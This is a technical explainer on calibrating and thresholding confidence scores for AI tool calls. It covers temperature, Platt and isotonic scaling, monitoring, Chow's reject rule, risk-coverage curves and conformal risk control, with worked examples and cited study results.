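Temperature scaling has one parameter, T. For a single score p, such as a judge's probability of "yes", the new score is

p′ = σ(L(p) / T)

where L gives the log-odds and σ turns log-odds back into a probability. A T above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5, and a T below 1 pushes them towards 0 and 1. A score of 0.95 has log-odds of 2.94. With T = 2, this becomes 1.47, which is a probability of 0.81.

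Platt scaling has two parameters:

p′ = σ(a × L(p) + b)

The slope a has the same effect as 1/T, and b moves all the scores up or down. This is logistic regression with a single signal. Software fits a and b by minimising the log loss, the average of −ln(probability given to the actual outcome).

| Raw score | Temperature, T = 2 | Platt, a = 0.5 and b = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
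| 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.86 |

Isotonic regression has no fixed formula. It finds the best-fitting map that never falls as the raw score rises. The method sorts the labelled calls by score and merges neighbouring groups whenever the higher-scoring group is less accurate. Here is an example with ten calls at each score:

| Raw score | Right calls out of 10 | New score |
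|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 8 | 0.7 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0.7 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.0 |

The calls scored 0.8 were less accurate than those scored 0.7, so the method merges the two groups and assigns both scores the combined accuracy of 14 out of 20.

Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression can correct different errors. Temperature scaling corrects scores that are too extreme or too cautious. Platt scaling can also correct scores that are too high across the whole range, which temperature scaling can't do because it leaves 0.5 at 0.5. Neither can lower only the scores above 0.95, because both apply a linear function to the log-odds. Isotonic regression can do this if it has enough labels.

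A strictly increasing map leaves the ranking of calls unchanged, so AUROC stays the same. If a wrong refund scored higher than a correct one before recalibration, it still does afterwards. Isotonic regression can't reverse the order of two calls either, but it can create ties, as it did with the calls at 0.7 and 0.8.

When questions have several options, temperature scaling can slightly change how their top answers rank by confidence. It raises every option's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose one question has two options with probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, and another has four options with 0.55, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15. With T = 0.5, the top probabilities become 0.69 and 0.82, so the second question's top answer now ranks higher.

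### Scores of exactly 1.0

In the isotonic example, all ten calls with a score of 0.9 were right, so the map gives every future call with that score a probability of 1.0. Ten calls are weak evidence for certainty. Even if such calls were right only 80% of the time, all ten would be right about 11% of the time.

This is most dangerous where the threshold is highest. A system that requires 0.999 before it deletes a file would accept every call in this group. It would still accept them all at 0.9999, and it couldn't pick out the safest calls because the scores are tied.

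Nandakishore (2026) encountered this problem in *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor*, a study whose main analyses were preregistered. The study tested a version of Laya that its developer had trained for four kinds of workflow, including invoices and security incidents. The labels came from another language model, so "right" means agreement with that model. Nandakishore fitted several maps on 1,000 decisions and tested them on 1,000 others.

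| Map | Log loss, fitting data | Log loss, new data | ECE, new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.711 | 0.703 | 0.204 |
| One temperature | 0.520 | 0.536 | 0.037 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.446 | 0.774 | 0.051 |

The plan required the map with the lowest log loss on the fitting data, which was isotonic regression. On new data, the recalibrated scores had a higher log loss than the original scores. The map had turned many high scores into exactly 1.0, and log loss penalises confident errors heavily. In one security incident, the model rated the severity as 3 with a recalibrated score of 1.0, but the unanimous label was 4. With a threshold of 0.70, 26 of the 177 accepted security decisions were wrong.

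Across all four workflows, 14.0% of the accepted decisions were wrong, against a target of 10%. The same threshold had given 9.2% on the fitting data. Nandakishore later traced the miss to fitting the map and choosing the threshold on the same decisions. A developer should use separate labelled calls for these two steps.

Simple adjustments can prevent false certainty. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, Khan and Misri (2026) suggest limiting isotonic scores to between 0.02 and 0.98. Another option is to add one imaginary right call and one imaginary wrong call to each group, so that ten right calls out of ten give a score of 11/12, or about 0.92. No call could then reach a threshold of 0.999, which is appropriate when the labels can't support such a high probability.

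Jev rounds its probabilities to two decimals, so some raw scores are exactly 1.00. Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, found that Jev gave one option 1.00 in about three quarters of its answers to five-option questions. The log-odds of 1.00 are infinite, so dividing them by a temperature has no effect. A developer can replace 1.00 with 0.995, the lowest value that rounds to it, and then fit a Platt map.

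### One map or several

Khan and Misri tested the released English version of Laya on 1,065 synthetic items, such as support tickets, hardware fault reports and opinions. None were tool calls, and a language model again generated the labels. The recipe is to compare scores with accuracy separately for each type of question before fitting anything.

| Question type | Items | Mean score | Share right | Fitted temperature |
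|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of 3 to 5 options | 681 | 0.63 | 68.7% | 0.75 |
| Choice of 12 options | 270 | 0.95 | 72.2% | 4.20 |
| Rating on ordered levels | 89 | 0.67 | 58.4% | 1.03 |
| Yes or no | 25 | 0.84 | 96.0% | 0.47 |

The group with 12 options was the worst. A threshold of 0.9 would not have helped much, since even among answers scored 0.99 or above, only 82% were right. Laya's settings explain part of the error. For questions with more than ten options, its configuration file sets the temperature to 0.1006. The software raises this to 0.5, which still makes the scores more extreme when they need to be less extreme.

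The four groups' separate ECEs averaged 0.143, but the pooled ECE was only 0.073 because scores that were too high on 12-option items partly offset scores that were too low on items with three to five options. Fitting one temperature to all items raised the pooled ECE to 0.173, since the two largest groups needed opposite corrections. Fitting one temperature per question type lowered it to 0.039 on held-out items.

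The same could happen with tools. A long call that sends an email will tend to have a lower product of token probabilities than a short share-price lookup, even if the two are equally reliable. A separate map for each tool would put both on the same scale. It can also improve the overall ranking by changing how one tool's calls rank against another's.

On Laya, recalibrating each question type with its own map greatly increased coverage. With a target error rate of 10%, a single threshold accepted 6.9% of items on the original scores, with 13.0% of those wrong, and 46.3% after recalibration, with 10.5% wrong. Setting a separate threshold for each type on the original scores did almost as well, accepting 45.4% with 10.3% wrong, so most of the gain came from treating the types separately.

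Question type is still a rough way to group items. Among questions with three to five options, the mean score was 0.22 below the accuracy for Japanese text and 0.15 above it for Arabic. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026), five decision models judged whether texts contained errors such as false facts or contradictions. The dataset explained 58% of the variation in their overconfidence, and the choice of model explained 15%. A developer who switches to a different kind of task should therefore expect to need a new map, even with the same judge.

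With many tools, most will have too few labels to fit their own calibration map. A reasonable compromise is to fit one slope for all tools and a separate b for each, with a penalty that keeps each b close to a shared value until the tool has enough labels to support a different one.

### How many labels a map needs

Khan and Misri repeated the fitting with different numbers of labels per question type. Ten labels per type were enough for temperature scaling to reduce the average ECE of the four groups from 0.143 to 0.089, and with up to 320 it reached 0.078. Platt scaling needed 20 labels per type to bring the error below 65% of its original value, and isotonic regression needed 80. With 40 or more labels per type, Platt scaling did better than temperature scaling, and it reached 0.046 with up to 320.

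These results suggest starting with temperature scaling, moving to Platt scaling at about 40 labels per group, and using isotonic regression only with considerably more labels. Nandakishore's isotonic map overfitted even with 1,000 labelled decisions, because it split them among separate curves for different question types and options. Platt scaling can also fail when nearly all the scores in a small group are close to 1. In one such group, Khan and Misri's basic fitting routine produced a slope of up to 79,820. Limiting how far the parameters could move at each step fixed this.

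ECE is hard to interpret in small groups. With 25 items, even a perfectly calibrated score can have an ECE of up to 0.195 by chance, compared with 0.052 for 681 items. A developer can find this chance level by simulating labels from the scores, so that a call scored 0.9 counts as right in 90% of the simulations, and computing ECE each time. A group whose real ECE is no higher than the chance level doesn't clearly need a correction.

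Supporting a very high probability takes many more labels than fitting the map. Brom calculated how many accepted answers someone would have to label, and find all correct, to be 95% sure that accuracy exceeds a target. The minimum is 58 for a target of 95%, 298 for 99% and 597 for 99.5%. A map fitted on 40 calls can output 0.99, but 40 labels are too few to support that number.

The labelled examples also have to be new to the model. Nandakishore trained another copy of Laya and fitted temperatures on two sets of decisions, one that the model had seen in training and one that it had not. ECE on the test cases was 0.024 with the unseen set and 0.087 with the seen set. The model was more accurate on the decisions it had seen, so the temperatures fitted to them made its scores too extreme. A developer who fine-tunes a model on tool calls should hold some of them out of training for calibration.

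### Are decision models calibrated as supplied?

*Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev in September 2026 on 37 text datasets covering topics such as sentiment, moderation and exam questions. In November, *Beyond Ranking* (Zhuang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared Jev's scores with human judgements of whether passages were relevant to search queries. The table shows these results alongside those for the two versions of Laya and the five models that Liu and colleagues tested.

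| Model and study | Task | Sample | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, Deußer and colleagues | Multiple choice, 22 datasets | 279,925 answers | 0.028 |
| Jev, Deußer and colleagues | Single yes/no questions | 8 datasets | 0.052 |
| Jev, Deußer and colleagues | Many yes/no questions about one text | Up to 28 questions per text | 0.168 |
| Jev, Zhuang and colleagues | Relevance of search results | 2,786 pairs | 0.211 |
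| Laya, workflow version, Nandakishore | Workflow decisions | 2,000 decisions | 0.214 |
| Laya, English version, Khan and Misri | Tickets, faults, opinions | 1,065 items | 0.073 |
| Five decision models, Liu and colleagues | Errors in texts | 9,852 items | 0.083 to 0.187 |

Jev was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions overall, but less so on difficult ones. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.279 on a dataset of emotions, where it answered 58.5% of questions correctly. Its top probability was higher than its accuracy on 20 of the 22 datasets.

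Single yes/no questions most closely resemble asking whether a tool call does what the user wanted. On those questions, Jev was slightly underconfident. It gave "yes" an average probability of 0.465, but "yes" was correct 51.8% of the time.

Splitting a judgement into many questions about one text can make the scores too high. When Jev was asked whether each of 28 emotions applied to a text, it gave "yes" an average probability of 0.209, but only 4.1% of the correct answers were "yes". It answers each question separately, so it doesn't take into account that usually only one or two of the emotions apply. A list of questions about rare faults, such as a wrong currency or a wrong account, might produce too many warnings in the same way. A Platt map for each question could correct this, because b can lower all of that question's scores.

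In the relevance study, human assessors judged only 66% of the pairs that Jev scored above 0.9 to be relevant. Jev also returned exactly 0 or 1 for 1,006 of the 2,786 pairs, and 158 of those were wrong. Zhuang and colleagues then applied a Platt map that they had fitted on 2,257 pairs from an earlier year. The map roughly halved ECE, from 0.211 to 0.100, and lowered the Brier score from 0.213 to 0.147, while AUROC stayed at 0.861.

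The wording of the question had a large effect on Jev's Brier score, which ranged from 0.196 to 0.322 across eight wordings. After a separate Platt map was fitted for each wording, no wording scored more than 0.009 worse than the main version. *System One models Are Not Better Rerankers* (2026) describes decision models as well calibrated on pairs from the same series of search benchmarks, but it used a different question. A developer should settle on a wording before fitting a map, and fit a new map whenever the wording changes.

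The workflow version of Laya was underconfident throughout, with a mean score of 0.553 and an accuracy of 76.7%, while the English version was badly overconfident on 12-option questions. Liu and colleagues found mostly mild overconfidence, except in GPT-6 Luna, which had an ECE of 0.187. When GPT-6 Luna checked a text against its source material, its verdicts were right less than half the time at every confidence level between 0.55 and 0.95.

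Decision models are therefore not reliably calibrated on a new task, even when they do well on average. A developer who uses one to judge tool calls should treat its probability as a raw score until tests on labelled calls show that it is calibrated.

### What undoes calibration after fitting

A map describes the calls it was fitted on, and several kinds of change can make it wrong.

The mix of requests can change. Suppose the share of right calls falls from 80% to 70% because users start making harder requests. If right calls still get the same range of scores as before, and so do wrong ones, the correction is simple:

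L(new score) = L(old score) − L(old base rate) + L(new base rate)

The correction lowers a score of 0.95 to 0.92. It amounts to changing only the intercept b in a Platt map, which takes fewer labels than refitting the whole map. But harder requests may also produce wrong calls with unusually high scores, and then this correction is not enough.

A change in the mix of questions can also expose errors that used to cancel out. The English version of Laya had a pooled ECE of 0.073 on Khan and Misri's items. If users had sent only the 12-option questions, its ECE would have been 0.225.

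Calibration is harder to carry over to new tools and new subjects. When Khan and Misri fitted temperatures on six of their seven sets of items and tested them on the seventh, the average error across question types was 0.099, compared with 0.073 when items from every set were available for fitting. Calibration got worse on two of the seven sets. The map from the relevance study worked for a new year of search queries, but it raised Jev's mean Brier score from 0.197 to 0.214 on four collections from other fields. A map fitted on one set of tools may therefore make the probabilities less accurate on another.

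A threshold that works on clean text can also fail on noisy text. In his October 2026 audit, Brom gave Jev and Laya short voice-assistant commands in English and Portuguese and asked which of five intents each command expressed. The audit did not involve tool calls. He drew 1,000 calibration samples of clean text and used each sample to choose a threshold meant to keep accepted answers at least 95% accurate. He then tested the thresholds on commands with typing errors in 10% of the words, some neighbouring words swapped, and no capitals, punctuation or accents.

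| Model and language | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, noisy | Thresholds that failed, clean | Thresholds that failed, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, English | 96.1% | 94.8% | 0% | 75% |
| Jev, Portuguese | 95.0% | 93.9% | 0% | 15% |
| Fine-tuned Laya, English | 97.3% | 93.9% | 0% | 97% |
| Fine-tuned Laya, Portuguese | 97.3% | 93.9% | 0% | 100% |

The thresholds left little room for error, so a small loss of accuracy was enough to miss the 95% target. In English, Jev's accepted answers were about 96.2% accurate, only 1.2 points above it. Thresholds chosen on English text also met the target in only 8 of 51 other language versions, although Jev's ECE never rose above 0.030 in any of them. A low ECE therefore doesn't guarantee that a strict threshold will still meet its accuracy target.

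High scores also gave little protection against typos. Brom searched for the typo that would most reduce the fine-tuned Laya's confidence in its original answer. One such typo per message changed 27.5% of 200 Portuguese decisions. Among the decisions he changed with a few typos, the median original probability was 0.9999. Random typos would change far fewer answers, because Brom chose these to be harmful. Developers should include real user messages, with their mistakes, among the calls they use for calibration.

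Updating a model can shift its confidence scores even if its accuracy barely changes. The released English Laya needed a temperature of 0.75 on questions with three to five options, while the retrained versions that Khan and Misri tested needed between 1.03 and 2.08. Reusing the old temperature on a retrained version would have adjusted its scores in the wrong direction. Updates to the model that writes the calls, the judge or the prompts can cause the same problem. Requesting a fixed model version, where the provider allows it, prevents unannounced changes.

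### When only some calls have labels

In normal use, most feedback comes from the calls a system runs, since the tool may return an error or the user may complain. Calls the system holds back produce no comparable feedback, so the labels are incomplete.

If the system runs only calls that score above 0.80, it collects no labels for calls that score lower. Calls that score between 0.60 and 0.80 might be right 95% of the time, but the system would keep holding them back, so there would be no labels to show this.

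Second, the calls that run may have passed other checks. In the earlier example, the error rate fell from 5% to 1.1% when an independent judge also had to score the call 0.95. A map fitted only on calls that passed both checks would raise a decode score of 0.95 to 0.99, which would be too high for a call the judge had not checked.

Third, a lack of complaints doesn't prove that a call was right. A user may never notice a refund to the wrong account. Counting every call without a complaint as right makes the measured accuracy too high.

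Labels from escalated calls are unrepresentative because human reviewers see mainly the doubtful calls, which are wrong more often than those the system runs. In simulated streams of 9,000 intent questions, Brom therefore used a separate random sample of 5% of accepted answers to watch for changes. This gave about 25 labels for every 500 questions, too few to detect a problem quickly. When new topics appeared partway through the stream, one system that retrained when the sample showed a problem typically did not start retraining until 1,924 questions after the change.

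Choosing a new threshold after every 500 questions worked better. When new topics appeared, 37% of the later periods fell below the 95% target, compared with 94% when the threshold stayed the same. But this method also sent many more questions to people and needed 302 labels per 1,000 questions.

### A monitoring procedure

1. For every proposed call, save the request, the raw signals, the recalibrated score, the tool, the versions of the model and the judge, and whether the system ran the call.
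2. Divide the calls into a few score levels and draw a random sample from each, including calls that the system held back. Draw the sample without looking at results or complaints.
3. Ask reviewers to label the sampled calls without seeing their scores, using the same rules as for the original labels. They can compare a call that never ran with the request, or run it in a test copy of the system.
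4. At each level, compare the accuracy with the mean score, and check whether chance could explain the gap.
5. To estimate the accuracy of all calls, weight each level by its share of the total.
6. If a level is clearly overconfident, raise the threshold for acting while looking for the cause. Then fit a new map on recent labels and test it on others.
7. Collect new labels as soon as the model, the judge, its questions or the tools change. Until a new tool has labels of its own, have the system ask or escalate before any call to it that could do harm.

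The table shows an invented week in which a system proposes 10,000 calls and reviewers label 200.

| Score level | All calls | Labelled | Mean score | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.95 | 6,000 | 80 | 0.98 | 74 | 0.93 |
| 0.80 to 0.95 | 2,500 | 40 | 0.89 | 35 | 0.88 |
| 0.50 to 0.80 | 1,000 | 40 | 0.67 | 30 | 0.75 |
| Below 0.50 | 500 | 40 | 0.30 | 14 | 0.35 |

Of the 200 labelled calls, 153 (76.5%) are correct, but this figure gives too much weight to calls with low scores. Weighting each score level by its number of calls gives an accuracy of 86.6%.

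Only the top level shows a clear problem. Its mean score is 0.98, so about 1.6 of its 80 labelled calls should be wrong, but 6 are. If the scores were calibrated, a result this bad would occur less than 1% of the time. The gaps at the other three levels could be due to chance. The top level also contains most of the calls, so an accuracy of 93% there would mean about 450 wrong calls a week instead of the expected 120.

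## The threshold for acting

A system that can only run a call or hold it back needs a threshold, the score above which it runs the call. If the score is calibrated, the best threshold depends only on how good or bad it is to run a correct call, run a wrong one, hold back a correct one, or hold back a wrong one.

### Deriving the threshold from four values

The table gives a value to each of the four possible outcomes. The unit is the benefit of running one right call.

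| | The call is right | The call is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The system runs it | 1 | −9 |
| The system holds it back | 0 | 0 |

If the call is right with probability p, running it has an expected value of

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−9) = 10p − 9

Suppose a correct tool call gains 1, a wrong one loses 9, and p is the probability that the call is correct. Running the call has an expected value of p − 9(1 − p) = 10p − 9. Holding it back is worth 0, so running is better when p is above 0.9. If a wrong call loses 99 instead of 9, the expected value is 100p − 99 and the threshold is 0.99.

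Subramani and colleagues give the general formula, which in simpler notation is

Threshold = B / (A + B)

A is the benefit of running a correct call instead of holding it back, and B is the benefit of holding back a wrong call instead of running it. Only their ratio matters, so a developer can measure both in euros, minutes of work or any other unit, as long as it is the same unit for both. If B is nine times A, running one wrong call cancels the benefit of running nine correct ones.

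Holding a call back also often makes the user wait. If the wait counts as a loss of 0.2 whether or not the call was right, A rises to 1.2 and B falls to 8.8, which lowers the threshold from 0.9 to 0.88.

### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow, an engineer at the computer maker Burroughs, derived this rule in 1957 for machines that read printed characters on documents such as cheques. A machine could name the character or reject it, for example so that a person could inspect it. *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (Agrawala, 1977) reprints that paper and Chow's 1970 sequel, *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*. Chow wrote the rule with a cost for an error (Wₑ), a rejection (Wᵣ) and a correct reading (W_c):

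t = (Wᵣ − W_c) / (Wₑ − W_c)

The machine accepts its most probable reading if the probability is at least 1 − t. The values in the table correspond to losses of 9, 0 and −1, so t is 1/10 and the threshold is again 0.9.

The rule depends only on which side of the threshold the probability is on, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out. At a threshold of 0.9, a system runs a call whether its probability is 0.92 or 0.99. A developer with few labels should therefore check calibration most carefully near the threshold.

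*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities are wrong. It proposes a separate threshold for each class and reports better results on remote-sensing images. Separate thresholds for each tool could similarly compensate for scores that are too high on one tool. Recalibrating each tool's scores is easier to maintain, because the thresholds then reflect only the consequences of acting or not acting.

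### Different costs for different calls

Chow already allowed some errors to be treated as more serious than others. Reading a 4 as an asterisk might be less serious than reading it as a 9, because a 9 looks like a valid number. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets the penalty for rejection depend on the input, so the threshold can change from case to case. For tool calls, Subramani and colleagues note that the values will often depend on the function and its arguments.

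These invented examples show how far the thresholds can differ:

| Call | Loss if wrong, when a right call gains 1 | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Read a public record | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Change a booking that can be changed back | 4 | 0.80 |
| Send a large payment | 99 | 0.99 |
| Delete files that have no backup | 9,999 | 0.9999 |

The arguments matter as much as the function. Suppose an automatic refund saves a shop €2 of staff time, and a wrong refund loses the whole amount. The threshold is then

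Threshold = amount / (amount + 2)

This gives a threshold of 0.90 for a refund of €18 and 0.99 for one of €198. The formula should use the amount in the finished call, since that is what the software would pay.

A well-chosen threshold can't make up for a bad score. For Eisele's mistaken refund of €19, the formula gives a threshold of 0.905, but the decision model's score was 0.936, so the refund would still have gone through.

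For some calls, a fixed rule is better than any threshold. The command `rm -rf /`, which deletes an entire file system, has almost no legitimate use in an assistant, so a developer can forbid it. Other deletions may be legitimate but too risky to run based on a score alone. A threshold of 0.9999 would require evidence from about 30,000 labelled deletions. If users ask for five deletions a day, a person can review them all in a few minutes.

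Fixed rules also work when the score is wrong. If the model and the judge both misread a request, the wrong call may score 0.99, but a rule that sends every deletion to a reviewer still applies. The developer also doesn't have to assign a number to the harm of losing a customer's files.

### What an overconfident score costs

Suppose 1,000 calls have a score of 0.95 and the threshold is 0.9, with a gain of 1 point for each right call and a loss of 9 for each wrong one. If the score is calibrated, 950 calls are right and the system gains 950 − 450 = 500 points. If only 72% of the calls are right, it gains 720 points and loses 2,520, a net loss of 1,800, so holding back all 1,000 calls would have been better.

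The raw decode probabilities in the MICE study caused losses of this kind on tool calls at the same threshold.

Small calibration errors do more harm when the threshold is stricter. If a correct call gains 1 point and a wrong call loses 99, calls with a confidence score of 0.995 should gain an average of 0.5 points each. If only 97% of them are correct, they lose an average of 2 points each, although the score is only 2.5 percentage points too high.

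An underconfident score does less damage. If calls that are right 95% of the time score only 0.85, the system holds them back and misses an average gain of 0.5 points per call. In this example, holding back a call forgoes at most 1 point, while running a wrong one loses 9. Assuming the lower probability is therefore safer when the labels leave doubt about calibration.

A system with confidence scores also has to outperform one without them. Subramani and colleagues include a baseline without scores, which runs every call if the base rate is above the threshold and no calls otherwise. With a base rate of 80% and a threshold of 0.9, the baseline runs nothing and gets a total of 0, so any confidence score with a negative total makes the system worse.

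### Risk-coverage curves

A risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage at every possible threshold. Coverage is the share of calls the system runs, and risk is the share of those calls that are wrong. To draw the curve, a developer sorts labelled calls from the highest score to the lowest and computes both numbers using each score as the threshold.

The table does this for 1,000 invented calls with calibrated scores. The last column gives the total value, adding 1 point for each right call and subtracting 9 for each wrong one.

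| Score | Calls with this score | Wrong | Coverage if the system runs these and all higher-scoring calls | Risk | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 400 | 4 | 40% | 1.0% | 360 |
| 0.95 | 200 | 10 | 60% | 2.3% | 460 |
| 0.85 | 200 | 30 | 80% | 5.5% | 360 |
| 0.60 | 100 | 40 | 90% | 9.3% | 60 |
| 0.30 | 100 | 70 | 100% | 15.4% | −540 |

The value is highest when the system runs calls that score 0.95 or more, as the threshold of 0.9 predicts.

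The area under the risk-coverage curve summarises it in one number, and lower is better. But the area averages over thresholds that a system may never use, so comparing coverage at the acceptable error rate is more useful when a developer knows that rate.

When a model gives only a few distinct confidence scores, a system has few thresholds to choose from. Sun, Sun and Geng (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, tested nine language models on three sets of yes/no classification tasks, without tool calls. Across 25 combinations of model and task, stated confidence gave between 1 and 13 possible thresholds. GPT-4o-mini had only two on one task, even though its scores ranked the examples well. Asking ten narrower questions and combining the answers with a regression raised this to 228, but it took ten model calls per example and made the ranking worse for some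 models.

### Setting a target accuracy or a review budget

A developer can set the threshold by requiring a certain accuracy or limiting how many calls people review, instead of assigning values to outcomes. These methods lead to different thresholds and behave differently when conditions change.

| Developer fixes | Threshold | Main requirement | If requests get harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values of the outcomes | From the formula | Calibrated scores | Coverage falls |
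| Target accuracy | The lowest that meets the target on labelled calls | Representative labels | Accuracy may fall below the target until the developer chooses a new threshold |
| Review budget | The score that holds back the affordable number of calls | A good ranking | The number of reviews stays the same and errors rise |

A threshold can be set to reach a target accuracy even if the scores aren't accurate probabilities. Alves and Vermeersch reached 95% accuracy on question answering with a threshold of 0.53, because the raw scores of their hidden-state classifier were too low. Of the answers left for review at that threshold, 43% were wrong, compared with 19% of all answers, so reviewers spent more of their time on real errors.

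A threshold that meets its target on the data used to choose it can miss that target on new data. Alves and Vermeersch divided their answers into ten parts, chose each threshold on nine and tested it on the tenth. One text classifier with a target of 97% reached only 94.2%, so its error rate was almost twice the intended rate.

A review budget can set the threshold without labels. If reviewers can handle 200 of the 1,000 calls in the table, the system holds back the 200 with the lowest scores and runs the other 800, of which 44 are wrong. Ye and colleagues took this approach when they tested tool calls, holding back the 30% with the lowest scores. This method limits the reviewers' workload but doesn't keep the number of errors among the calls that run to an acceptable level.

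The default threshold in a decision model's interface does not account for these choices. Husain and Saha describe a model that scores every failure 0.40 and every success 0.10, where a higher score means that failure is more likely. A threshold of 0.30 separates them perfectly, while the usual default of 0.50 catches no failures. They also tested six decision models on 100 records of conversations and actions by an apartment-leasing agent. They looked for thresholds at which at least 80% of the flagged records contained errors and the model caught at least 80% of the errors. Only three of the six models had such a threshold.

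### Average accuracy and accuracy at the threshold

A threshold of 0.9 applies to each call separately, while a target accuracy of 90% applies to the average of all the calls that run.

In the table above, a developer with a target of 90% average accuracy could run every call that scores 0.60 or more, since those calls average 90.7%. But the calls at 0.60 are right only 60% of the time, so running them gains 60 points and loses 360. The average stays above 90% because the highest-scoring calls are very accurate, but the total value drops to 60 points, compared with 460 at a threshold of 0.9.

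Chow proved that if the probabilities are correct, the error rate is at most one minus the threshold, or 10% for a threshold of 0.9. The error rate is usually much lower because most accepted cases score well above the threshold, and in the table it is 2.3%.

The threshold t also determines how many more calls must be held back to prevent one more error. Near a threshold of 0.9, it takes about ten calls, and near 0.99, about 100. Preventing the last few errors therefore requires holding back the most calls per error. In the table, holding back the 100 calls at 0.30 prevents 70 errors, while holding back the 200 calls at 0.95 prevents only 10.

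If the scores are correct probabilities, adding up 1 minus the score for every call that runs also predicts the number of errors without labels. For the 600 calls that score 0.95 or more, this gives 400 × 0.01 + 200 × 0.05 = 14 errors. If reviewers find many more, the score is overconfident.

### How many labels a strict threshold needs

Suppose a developer wants to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the calls above a threshold are wrong. According to Brom's figures, the developer would need to check at least about 300 of these calls and find no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of finding no errors in n randomly chosen calls would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% when n is about 300.

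Showing that the error rate is below a small limit e takes about 3/e calls if none of them contains an error, so a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 calls. For the 1% limit, one error in the sample raises the requirement from 300 calls to about 470, and two errors raise it to about 630.

A good system can easily fail a test that requires 300 calls without an error. If its true error rate is 0.5%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of passing. Developers should plan for a larger sample that allows a few errors.

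The labels must come from calls that score above the threshold. If 60% of calls do, a random sample of 500 proposed calls contains about 300 of them. Testing these 300 measures only the average accuracy of calls above the threshold. To show the same accuracy for calls just above the threshold, the developer needs 300 labeled calls from that range. If 2% of calls fall within it, the system has to propose about 15,000 calls to produce 300.

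This calculation is also valid only if the developer chose the threshold before looking at the labels. If the developer tries 20 thresholds and keeps one that passes, it is more likely to have passed by luck. If all 20 had an error rate of exactly 1% and the tests were independent, at least one would pass 64% of the time. In practice, the tests share many calls, which lowers this figure, but it can still be well above 5%.

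### Risk control with a guarantee

Conformal risk control lets a developer use labelled calls to choose a threshold that limits the expected loss on the next call. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) proves this for any bounded loss that never increases as the decision rule becomes stricter. For tool calls, the loss can be 1 if the system runs a wrong call and 0 otherwise, which meets the condition because raising the threshold can only change a 1 to a 0.

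With n labelled calls, the method picks the lowest threshold at which

(wrong calls that run + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the highest acceptable average loss. The extra 1 in the numerator treats the next call as if it were wrong and ran. With α = 0.02 and the 1,000 calls in the table, running calls that score 0.95 or more gives 15/1,001, or 1.5%. Including the calls at 0.85 gives 4.5%, so the method stops at 0.95.

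The guarantee covers the chance that the next proposed call runs and is wrong. That chance is lower than the error rate among calls that run, because calls the system holds back count as zero loss. In the example, the 14 errors are 1.4% of all proposed calls but 2.3% of those that run.

The basic method can't directly limit the error rate among the calls that run, because that rate can rise with the threshold. If ten calls run and one is wrong, the rate is 10%. If a higher threshold holds back five of the correct calls, the rate rises to 20%. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the theory to losses that can rise with the threshold, provided that the rule for choosing the threshold is stable, meaning roughly that adding one labelled case changes the outcome little.

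The guarantee is also an average over possible sets of labelled calls, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states. An unlucky set can produce a threshold whose risk exceeds α. Because the guarantee is only an average, the method can use a 1% target with only 99 labelled calls, while showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1% takes about 300.

### Testing several thresholds

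The Learn-Then-Test method gives the stronger kind of guarantee. It tests thresholds on labelled calls and limits the chance of accepting any threshold whose error rate exceeds the permitted one. One way is to divide the 5% chance of a false pass equally among the tests. With 20 thresholds, each test gets 0.25%, and the number of error-free calls needed to show an error rate below 1% rises from 300 to about 600.

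Fixed-sequence testing avoids this increase. The developer orders the thresholds before seeing the labels, usually from strictest to loosest, then tests each one at the full 5% level and stops at the first failure. An unsafe threshold can be accepted only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes its test, which happens at most 5% of the time.

Here is how this works for the calls in the table, with a limit of 3% on the error rate among running calls:

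- At 0.99, 4 of 400 calls are wrong. If the true error rate were 3%, so few errors would occur less than 1% of the time, so this threshold passes.
- At 0.95, 14 of 600 are wrong. The observed rate of 2.3% is below the limit, but a true rate of 3% would produce 14 or fewer errors about 20% of the time. This threshold fails and the procedure stops.

The system therefore runs only calls with a confidence score of 0.99. The guarantee lowers coverage from 60% to 40%, and more labels might recover some of the difference.

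The method also works with more than one parameter. *CARE* (2026), a safety layer for medical summaries, uses conformal risk control to limit invented statements with a single threshold. To limit omissions, it must choose two parameters together, so it uses fixed-sequence testing. A tool-using system that requires both a high combined score and a minimum judgement could also use fixed-sequence testing to set its two thresholds.

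### What the guarantees assume

Conformal risk control assumes that the labelled calls and the next call are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability, so past calls are a fair guide to the next one. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends the method to data that may violate this assumption. The changes that undo calibration, such as a new tool or a model update, could also break the assumption. Several calls from one conversation provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated calls, because one misunderstanding can affect them all.

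Even if the assumption holds, the guarantee applies to the whole mix of calls. If deletions make up 1% of proposed calls, the system could wrongly run every one of them and still satisfy a 2% limit. A developer can set a separate limit for each risky tool or assign a larger loss to more serious errors. For refunds of up to €100, the loss could be the amount wrongly paid divided by 100. With α = 0.005, the expected wrongful payment is at most €0.50 per proposed refund.

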